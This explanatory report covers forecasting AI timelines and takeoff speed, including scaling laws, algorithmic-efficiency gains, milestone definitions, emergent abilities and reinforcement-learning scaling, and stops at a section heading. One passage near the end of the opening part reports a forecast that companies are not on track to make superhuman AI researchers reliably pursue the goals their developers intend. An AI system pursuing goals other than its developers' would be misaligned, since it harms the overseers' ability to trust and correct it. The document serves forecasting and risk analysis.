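# Forecasting AI timelines and takeoff speed when results depend on how models are designed and trained

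## What is forecast, and how a model's design enters the forecast

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and how fast it will improve afterwards. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. For example, a 50% chance that AI automates its own research by 2030 is one point on a timeline. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from one stated milestone to a much higher one, such as from automating its own research to surpassing every human expert. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that this takes no more than two years.

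The AI systems being forecast do not exist yet, and nobody knows what architecture or training recipe they will use. The *architecture* is the structure of the neural network. For example, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory, while a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates each word directly to the words before it. The *training recipe* is everything else that shapes a model in training: the data, the optimizer that adjusts the network's internal numbers, hyperparameters such as the size of each adjustment, reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the random seed that sets the starting values.

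These choices affect what a model can do, when a given ability arrives and how the model behaves. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Its developers trained it further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, at about 0.1% of the original training cost. It then beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and about twenty times the training computation, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. A forecaster who counted only computation would have expected those scores to require a much bigger model, and so to arrive later. Similarly inexpensive training can also change behavior. InstructGPT is an existing model that was trained further, first on examples of people following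 instructions and then on a learned estimate of human preferences. It followed instructions far better than its predecessor but did no better on many standard language tests.

### Compute, loss and efficiency

Most quantitative forecasts start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training a model. It has the great merit that one can count it, and can project it from budgets and chip production. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its compute, size or data. The basic version, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives with slightly different letters, is

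L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no reader can fully predict the next word of a text. A sets how far the loss is above E at a given amount of compute, and the exponent α sets how fast this excess shrinks as compute grows.

The forecast date depends heavily on the scaling exponent, α. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), as Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, and halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. That is 1,024 times as much if α is 0.10, and about 320 times if α is 0.12. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. At that rate, halving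 the excess takes 4.9 years if α is 0.10 and 4.1 years if it is 0.12, so a difference of 0.02 in the exponent moves the date by about ten months.

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a better algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance, so an innovation that halves the requirement has a gain of 2. To calculate it, Davidson and colleagues compare the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved model, and divide C′ by C. For Toolformer, the gain on the mathematics tests is more than 20. The gain depends on the test. For InstructGPT, it exceeds 3,900 at following instructions, but there is no gain on many other language tests.

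*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 5 × 10^26. Many forecasting models use this measure because it combines hardware and algorithmic progress in a single quantity. But it assumes that a fivefold efficiency gain at one scale holds at every scale, which can be badly wrong.

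Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If the gain is a constant k, the new loss is E + A·(kC)^(−α). This is the old law with a smaller A, so the exponent is unchanged and the fractional saving is the same at every level of compute. If instead the new method has a larger exponent α′ and the same floor, setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to C^(1−α/α′). With exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, a fivefold gain in a small experiment becomes roughly sixteenfold at a thousand times the compute. A forecaster who assumed the gain stayed fivefold would predict too late a date.

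### Fixing the target

None of this gives a date until the forecaster has specified the event being forecast. The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but definitions of it differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organization RAND, uses an older survey's definition, which requires machines only to match a typical human in most professions.

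The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers milestones closer to AI research. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

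| Milestone | What AI must do | Standard of comparison | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, physical work included | Human workers, on quality and cost | Tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service |
| AC | The coding of a leading AI company | That company's software engineers | Choose which research to pursue |
| SAR | AI research as a whole | The world's best human researchers, without AI | Work in other fields |
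| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | Physical work |

These milestones don't follow a single order of difficulty. A company could have a SAR when no robot can wire a house, which the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 thought was about 17 years away. TED-AI requires more than the older definition of HLMI, which was based on a typical human, but less than the current one, because TED-AI excludes manual work.

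The phrase "more cheaply" also makes the forecast depend on design. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second model grades 100 candidate answers and submits the best. This raised scores on a mathematics test more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce. A system that reaches human quality this way might pass a test of ability but not qualify as HLMI, because its answers cost too much.

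Forecasts that look contradictory may be about different things. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. These forecasts differ partly because they were made three years apart, and partly because HLMI requires a great deal of physical work, such as plumbing and wiring, that SAR and TED-AI do not.

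A forecast should also specify which stage of a milestone it predicts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long or short. American manufacturing saw the productivity gains from electrification two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but software spreads through the cloud, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could therefore both be right.

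Even people who know the difference between feasibility and adoption can still confuse them. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe that estimate as requiring economic deployment. Some respondents may have read the question the same way, which is one of several possible reasons why the median answer was 2116 rather than 2047.

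A model's design most directly affects the first of these dates, when a capability comes to exist. The other dates depend more on law, cost and the habits of firms.

### Where design uncertainty comes from

*Design uncertainty* is uncertainty about what architecture and training recipe future systems will use, and what effects those choices will have. Its three sources differ considerably in how much they can change a forecast.

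Results can vary between runs of the same training recipe. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a public family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed only in random seed. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, though at different points in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also found that, on some tasks, results across seeds form two clusters, while the training losses of 80 runs form a single smooth hump. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ in what they can do.

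These results come from tiny models and narrow skills. Since bigger models picked up the skill earlier and more reliably, chance differences between runs probably shift the date of a broad milestone less than the other sources do, especially when several companies are trying to reach it. They matter more for a skill that current models can barely learn, where a company may only afford one run that is large enough.

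A larger source is improvement within the present paradigm, such as new optimizers, better data, and adjustments to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" one in which they undid four changes made since 2017, including the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer) and the way the model encodes word order. The two models' scaling curves had nearly the same exponent. Most single changes saved less than half the compute, and several changes together saved less than the product of their individual savings. Improvements of this kind shift the curve without changing its shape, which makes their effect fairly easy to forecast. The main unknowns are how many there will be and how fast they will come.

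*Paradigm change* is a change of design large enough that trends measured on earlier systems may no longer apply. The move from LSTMs to Transformers is the best-measured example. In the same experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Their scaling exponents differed, so even perfect measurements of LSTMs in 2016 would have given a forecaster the wrong slope for the Transformers that followed. The gap widened within the measured range, but all the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so its size at modern scale is an extrapolation.

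There are hints that the Transformer could itself be improved on. Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines information across positions without the Transformer's attention mechanism, was ten times better at learning the relevant pattern in one artificial task. This is weak evidence about the future of AI, but it does show that some obstacles to learning come from the architecture and would go away if it were replaced.

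### Uncertain numbers and uncertain models

A forecast can be wrong because a number in its model is wrong or because the model has the wrong form. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form the forecaster assumes is correct. For example, if an eight-year-old is 128 centimeters tall and grows 5 to 7 centimeters a year, the child will be between 138 and 142 centimeters tall at ten. Measuring the growth rate more carefully would narrow that range.

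*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether the form of the model is right. Extending the same straight line to age thirty, at 6 centimeters a year, predicts that the child will be 2.6 meters tall. Measuring the growth rate to the millimeter would not correct this error, because children stop growing.

Scaling-law forecasts are uncertain both in their fitted parameters and in whether the same curve will continue to hold. Zhao and Ren show that an error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates beyond the runs used to fit it. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted excess loss is off by about 5% at ten times the compute of the largest test run, and by about 20% at ten thousand times. More test runs would reduce this parameter uncertainty, but a change in the data or the optimization can change the curve itself, as they also note. Zhao describes a scaling law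 as an empirical regularity within a family of experiments, useful while architecture, data mixture, optimizer, tokenizer (which cuts text into units) and evaluation stay comparable. We would therefore learn very little about an untried design from more runs of today's design.

Improvement within a paradigm mostly produces parameter uncertainty, while paradigm change mostly produces structural uncertainty. But a modeler can also treat paradigm change as a parameter, such as a 5% chance each year that the slope changes. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because there is hardly any data from which to estimate the 5%.

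### From inputs to risk

A complete forecast is a chain of estimates, each of which feeds the next:

inputs → efficiency → abilities → milestone date → takeoff → risk

The inputs are compute, data and research labor. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, which is the first part of the forecast that depends on the unknown design. If a forecaster is unsure of future training compute by a factor of two and of future efficiency by a factor of three, effective compute is uncertain by up to a factor of six. At 4.1-fold growth a year, that is about 15 months of progress, not counting uncertainty about what the models can do.

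Predicting abilities from loss adds more uncertainty, because performance on a particular task can jump suddenly even as loss falls smoothly. The milestone date then depends on which abilities the chosen definition requires. Takeoff adds feedback, because once AI does a good share of AI research, its abilities affect how quickly efficiency improves and possibly which architecture comes next. An error in the forecast's initial assumptions about design can therefore grow as the feedback repeats.

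A forecast of risk depends on all the earlier forecasts. Risk depends on how much time people have between milestones to test and correct their systems. It also depends on how those systems behave, which the training recipe can alter even when architecture and compute stay the same. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a SAR reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If they are right, a forecast that gives the correct date for SAR could still misjudge the danger, because a training recipe that nobody has written yet will shape the system's goals.

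## How well a model's abilities can be predicted from its design

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Forecasters usually predict a model's score on a test in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict its loss from its training compute, then use a second curve, fitted to existing models, to predict the score from the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how Meta forecast the scores of its Llama 3 models this way. Meta measured loss by how little probability a model gave to the correct answers on multiple-choice tests. The second curve was S-shaped, flat where models did little better than guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near the top.

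The first step, predicting a model's loss, can be very accurate. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with the architectures of two public language models, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture. The laws predicted the loss of four larger training runs, with up to about ten times the compute, to within 0.5%. The predictions were less accurate when the researchers trained a small Qwen3.5-style model on about 130 tokens (units of text) per parameter, compared with about 10 in the runs of that size used to fit the law. The law then predicted too high a loss every time, by about 1% on average and by up to 1.7%.

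Loss is easier to predict than ability because it is an average over a huge number of words, which draw on many different skills. If a model learns one skill early and another late, the effects on the loss largely cancel out. A test score depends on far fewer skills, and most tests mark an answer only as right or wrong.

The second step, predicting task scores from loss, sometimes works well too. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fitted separate loss curves for each architecture and an S-curve for each of 17 tasks. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, this method predicted a combined score of 0.384, and the model scored 0.387. But as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, such forecasts usually assume that average loss alone is enough to predict every task score, and that the relationship follows an S-curve.

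### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in score

Even if both assumptions hold, the steepness of the S-curve causes trouble. Suppose the score S on some task depends on the loss L as follows:

S(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(40(L − 2.5)))

A model with a loss of 2.5 gets half the answers right. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 2.5 and the prediction is slightly off, the true score could be anywhere in these ranges:

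| Error in predicted loss | True loss | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5% | 2.488 to 2.513 | 38% to 62% |
| Up to 1% | 2.475 to 2.525 | 27% to 73% |
| Up to 1.5% | 2.463 to 2.538 | 18% to 82% |

The slope of the curve is 40·S(1 − S), which is greatest when the score is 50%. On the flat part, at a predicted loss of 2.6, the score is about 2%, and an error of 0.5% in the loss changes the score by only about one percentage point. So a forecasting method can look accurate while models fail at a task and become inaccurate when they start to succeed.

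A 0.5% error in the loss, which moves the score by 12 points, moves the forecast date by only about six weeks. Under the scaling law from the previous section, with an exponent of 0.10 and a minimum loss of 1.7, lowering the loss by that much from 2.5 takes about 17% more compute, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Not knowing where the steep part of the curve lies causes a much larger error in the date. If models reach 50% at a loss of 2.4 instead of 2.5, they need 3.8 times as much compute, which takes about 11 months longer. Nobody can locate the steep part well until some models' scores have started to rise, because before then all the scores are close to zero.

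### When loss does not predict ability

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models to check whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. They did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or had no trend.

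That 39% depends on the experiments as well as the tasks. One research group found an irregular trend on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while another group, which offered a different number of answer choices, found a clean one. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The criterion behind the 39% was also strict, since it counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure.

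*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a much tidier relationship, in which models of every size and training strategy fall on a single curve relating loss to score. However, its accuracy figures are averages over five tasks, which can hide irregularities in individual tasks. For harder tests, such as mathematics and programming, it replaces accuracy with the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise substantially before the model produces that answer.

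Loss is most informative when all the models learn from the same data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the Transformer on the same text and found that models with equal loss had similar scores on several easy tests. When the training data differ, the comparison can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. The 2025 analysis compared models trained on two collections of text, RedPajama and C4. Among models with the same loss on web text, those trained on RedPajama did better on a question-answering test. Among models with the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better.

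Models with very different architectures can have similar losses but very different test scores, even when they are trained on the same data. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures on the same text, then trained each a little further on the test tasks. Their smallest Transformer had a loss of 2.47. A convolutional network of about the same size, which combines each word only with its neighbors, had a loss of 2.50. On a reading test, the Transformer scored 73.6 and the convolutional network 49.5. A forecaster who predicted the convolutional network's score from its loss, using a curve fitted to Transformers, would have overestimated it by more than 20 points.

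A model's abilities also depend on how it is trained. After training on 150 billion tokens, one of Wang and colleagues' models did about as well as guessing on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, scoring 26.5%. After another 10 billion tokens, in a stage meant to teach it to handle long documents, it scored 67.2%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions, because the model's average score on question-answering tests without that format rose only from 52.6 to 56.0. But it also improved at mathematics, where the tests are not multiple-choice, from 3.2 to 18.6. A forecaster who had looked only at the first stage would have concluded that a model of this size could not do the ARC test.

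Forecasters can predict performance more accurately with a measure designed for the task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict scores at 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 5.9 percentage points with loss, 5.5 with compute, and 2.4 with measures based on expert solutions to each task. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the words that matter for a task, which cut the typical error on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 15 points to 4. Both methods need a well-defined task with examples, which nobody has for a milestone as broad as HLMI.

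### Sudden abilities and random seeds

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger models suddenly have. If such jumps are common, researchers can learn little from small models about what large ones will do. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only when every part is right, a model that gets each part right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of questions. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time succeeds on 11%, and at 95% it succeeds on 60%.

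Scoring does not explain every sharp jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the tasks with sharp jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, stayed abrupt under gradual scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested whether chance plays a part. The researchers made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset the last layers of each to different random values, and trained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies could not answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups: some still failed, while others scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least that well. The two groups at 10% remained distinct when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers, so the split was not an artifact of scoring.

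This work supports part of each position. A single model's ability can make a real jump, as Wei and colleagues believed, but the chance of a jump can rise gradually with size. When the researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, while the average rose much more smoothly. However, the Qwen experiment varied only the last layers of an existing model, and much of what it measured was whether the model learned the answer format. Nobody has trained dozens of copies of a leading model to see whether their abilities differ in the same way.

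Baherwani and colleagues found that the sudden jumps in their small Transformers' abilities likely happened when the models learned new attention patterns. These patterns determine which earlier words a Transformer uses to predict the next one. The researchers copied some of them from a model that had just learned a skill into the last saved version that lacked it. The older version could then do most of what the newer one could.

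For skills like these, a forecaster should predict the chance of success separately from the score of a successful run. If 30% of runs learn a skill and then score 90%, while the rest score zero, the average is 27%, a score that no run gets. If five companies each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what leading models can do in mathematics and programming, and scaling laws for pretraining loss do not cover it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question. They fitted this curve to the share of mathematics problems a model solves:

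R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and the curve closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

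They then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether it moved the ceiling or only the speed of reaching it:

| Change to the recipe | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer loss functions (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | Much higher | |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each training step | Higher | Slower at first |
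| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's results with a sixth of its compute |
| Generating answers continuously while the model trains | Almost the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalizing rewards | Almost the same | Almost the same |

Three runs of the final recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the gain from more precise arithmetic is much too large to be due to chance.

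A recipe that improves a model quickly can have a low ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with B equal to 2. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 processor-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 65% and takes 2,000 to get halfway. The first leads by 38% to 29% after 1,000 hours, but the second leads by 63% to 55% after 10,000.

Which choices set the ceiling is less clear than the table suggests. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling barely moved, even when they reversed the choice of loss function or the more precise arithmetic. Extra precision did still help a larger model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a 2026 review, lists loss design and precision among the choices that mainly affect speed, and data, answer-checking and architecture among those that can move the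 ceiling. The effect of a choice evidently depends on the rest of the recipe, so a forecaster cannot simply add up the gains from separate experiments.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate early. When C is far below C_mid, the gain is roughly (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B. If B is 2, doubling the possible gain (A − R₀) and multiplying C_mid by 1.41 gives almost the same early curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* and instead used a straight line, where each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the score. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted how well it did afterwards, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. A language model trained on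 mathematical text followed the same pattern. Ordinary scaling laws may therefore remain useful even when much of the final ability comes from reinforcement learning.

All of these forecasts concern problems similar to those used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The accuracy of fitted curves also varied with the subject and the training data. A good forecast of mathematical ability is therefore weak evidence about when the same training will produce a model capable of research or engineering.

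### Why small comparisons of architectures mislead

Researchers can rarely afford to test a new architecture at full scale, so they compare small versions, but the ranking may change as the models grow. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary Transformer at the smallest size, 2.45 against 2.47. At the largest size its loss was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, even though it used slightly more computation. Of all ten architectures, the ordinary Transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found a similar reversal among vision models, but it measured how closely they resembled brain activity, which is only indirect evidence about ability.

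Poor tuning can also produce a false ranking. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters. In 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. When the researchers tried only four settings at each size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A new architecture that has had little tuning can therefore look worse than a familiar one because of a difference in tuning that would matter much less at full scale. This problem may shrink as researchers learn how the best settings change with size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, too, the best model size and learning rate follow power laws in compute.

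Long extrapolations remain uncertain even when models are carefully tuned. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Placing them before each main step ("pre-norm") worked better than placing them after it ("post-norm") at the sizes tested. The forecast for much larger models depended on an assumption about E, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Pre-norm was forecast to stay ahead if both designs had the same E, but post-norm would eventually overtake it if each had its own. Small models' losses are so far above E that they hardly constrain its value. The researchers favored pre-norm partly because it was much easier to tune, a practical advantage that scaling curves don't measure.

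### Pooling many model families

Trends across many model families are often smoother than the trend within any one of them. Suppose each family's score differs from the general trend by about 10 points because of factors such as its data or tuning. If these differences are independent, the average of 25 families will typically be off by 2 points.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, pooled results from about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. Among models without further training, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less. For fully trained models, this top-2% boundary was a much smoother S-curve, partly because it leaves out models that scored poorly. The curve shows what the most successful developers achieve with a given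 amount of compute, and any particular model may fall well short of it.

On four of six tests, a boundary fitted so that 98% of one period's models scored below it also held for the next period, when between 96% and 100% of models did. That is encouraging, but most of the periods were only three months long, and the researchers compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered. The results therefore provide little evidence about much larger models. Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. Since the size was fixed, better training must account for most of that rise.

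Pooling removes only errors that differ between families. If all 25 families in the example also share an error of 5 points because they use similar architectures, the average will typically be off by 5.4 points, and adding more such families will never bring that below 5. Zhang and colleagues note that a new type of architecture or training recipe could raise the whole boundary.

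## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

A forecaster who projects abilities from compute also needs to know how fast better designs cut the compute that each ability requires. Published estimates run from less than 2-fold to more than 10-fold a year. Some of that spread is measurement error, but much of it comes from researchers using the term "algorithmic progress" for different things they measure.

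### Reruns, ablations and regressions

The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how much compute successive algorithms need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reimplemented well-known image classifiers and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. They thought this could be an underestimate, partly because only AlexNet's developers had tuned their model for that level of accuracy and because the count left out savings from less precise arithmetic.

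The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that in computer vision the rate could vary by about a factor of ten between an easy target and a hard one. An early model may need an enormous amount of compute to match today's best, if it can match it at all, so a hard target makes almost all of the progress look algorithmic.

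An *ablation* measures one improvement at a time. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an alternative, retuned the learning rate and retrained the model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could achieve.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
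|---|---|
| Normalizing before each main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original sinusoidal one | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule instead of the worst of three | Under 1.05 |

Ablations require someone to run the old methods again. A *regression* instead uses results that developers have already published. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered about 231 models with a known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on standard texts. Leaving out some details, they fitted

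L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication year and Y₀ a reference year. The exponential factors make the predicted loss fall over time even if N and D stay the same, and a and b set how fast. The fit implies that a parameter becomes twice as useful every (α/a)·ln 2 years, and a token every (β/b)·ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6·N·D, so the two gains multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

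Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. This is a gain of 2.7-fold a year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, their results imply a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same total for 2012 to 2023, which lowers the implied annual gain from 3.0-fold to 2.5-fold because it covers eleven years instead of nine. Ho and colleagues also warned that they did not observe a gain that large in their data.

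Their preferred formula assumes that an innovation saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well. The historical record therefore fits both equal improvement at all scales and improvement that mostly benefits large models, and experiments are needed to tell which is right.

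### Small gains that do not multiply

Multiplying the gains in the table would overstate progress. Gundlach and colleagues' single gains implied that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the "retro" one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, multiplication predicted 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. (Individual training curves, in place of fitted scaling curves, gave 2.7 and 5.9 for the two measured gains, so these are rough numbers too.)

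Their explanation is that components suit one another. A Model T engine in a modern car would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T, so anyone who tested engines that way would overestimate how much engines had improved.

These gains fall far short of 22,000-fold. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each token) brings the total at small scale to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

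### Gains that grow with compute

Part of the explanation is that some innovations, those with a larger scaling exponent, save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. To reach an excess loss of x, the old method needs compute of (A/x)^(1/α) and the new one (A′/x)^(1/α′), so the gain is

G(x) = (A/x)^(1/α) / (A′/x)^(1/α′) = constant × (1/x)^(1/α − 1/α′)

If only the multiplier changes, the power is zero and the gain does not depend on x. If α′ is larger than α, the power is positive, so the gain keeps growing as the target gets harder.

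Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, which makes the power about 4.2. Lowering the excess loss from 3.4 to 2.5 should therefore multiply the Transformer's advantage by 3.6. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 to 29, a factor of 3.7. The advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute, or 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's. The retro Transformer's exponent, 0.089, was close to the modern one's.

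A gain can also depend on scale when the architecture stays the same. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced it with the Chinchilla rule, named after their model. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla rule takes 3.7 times less compute to reach the Kaplan model's loss. The same formulas give a reduction of only 1.8-fold at 10^21 FLOP and about 7-fold at 10^23.

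Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated everything to 2023 budgets:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including 2-fold for mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total (before rounding) | 3,360 |

Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms, which attributes 88% of the total to the first two changes. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the Transformer's advantage over other architectures at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They modeled its effect only as a constant proportional cut in loss.

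The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year over eleven years, which still leaves it 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold. For somebody with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period is about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than hardware improved.

### The choice of baseline
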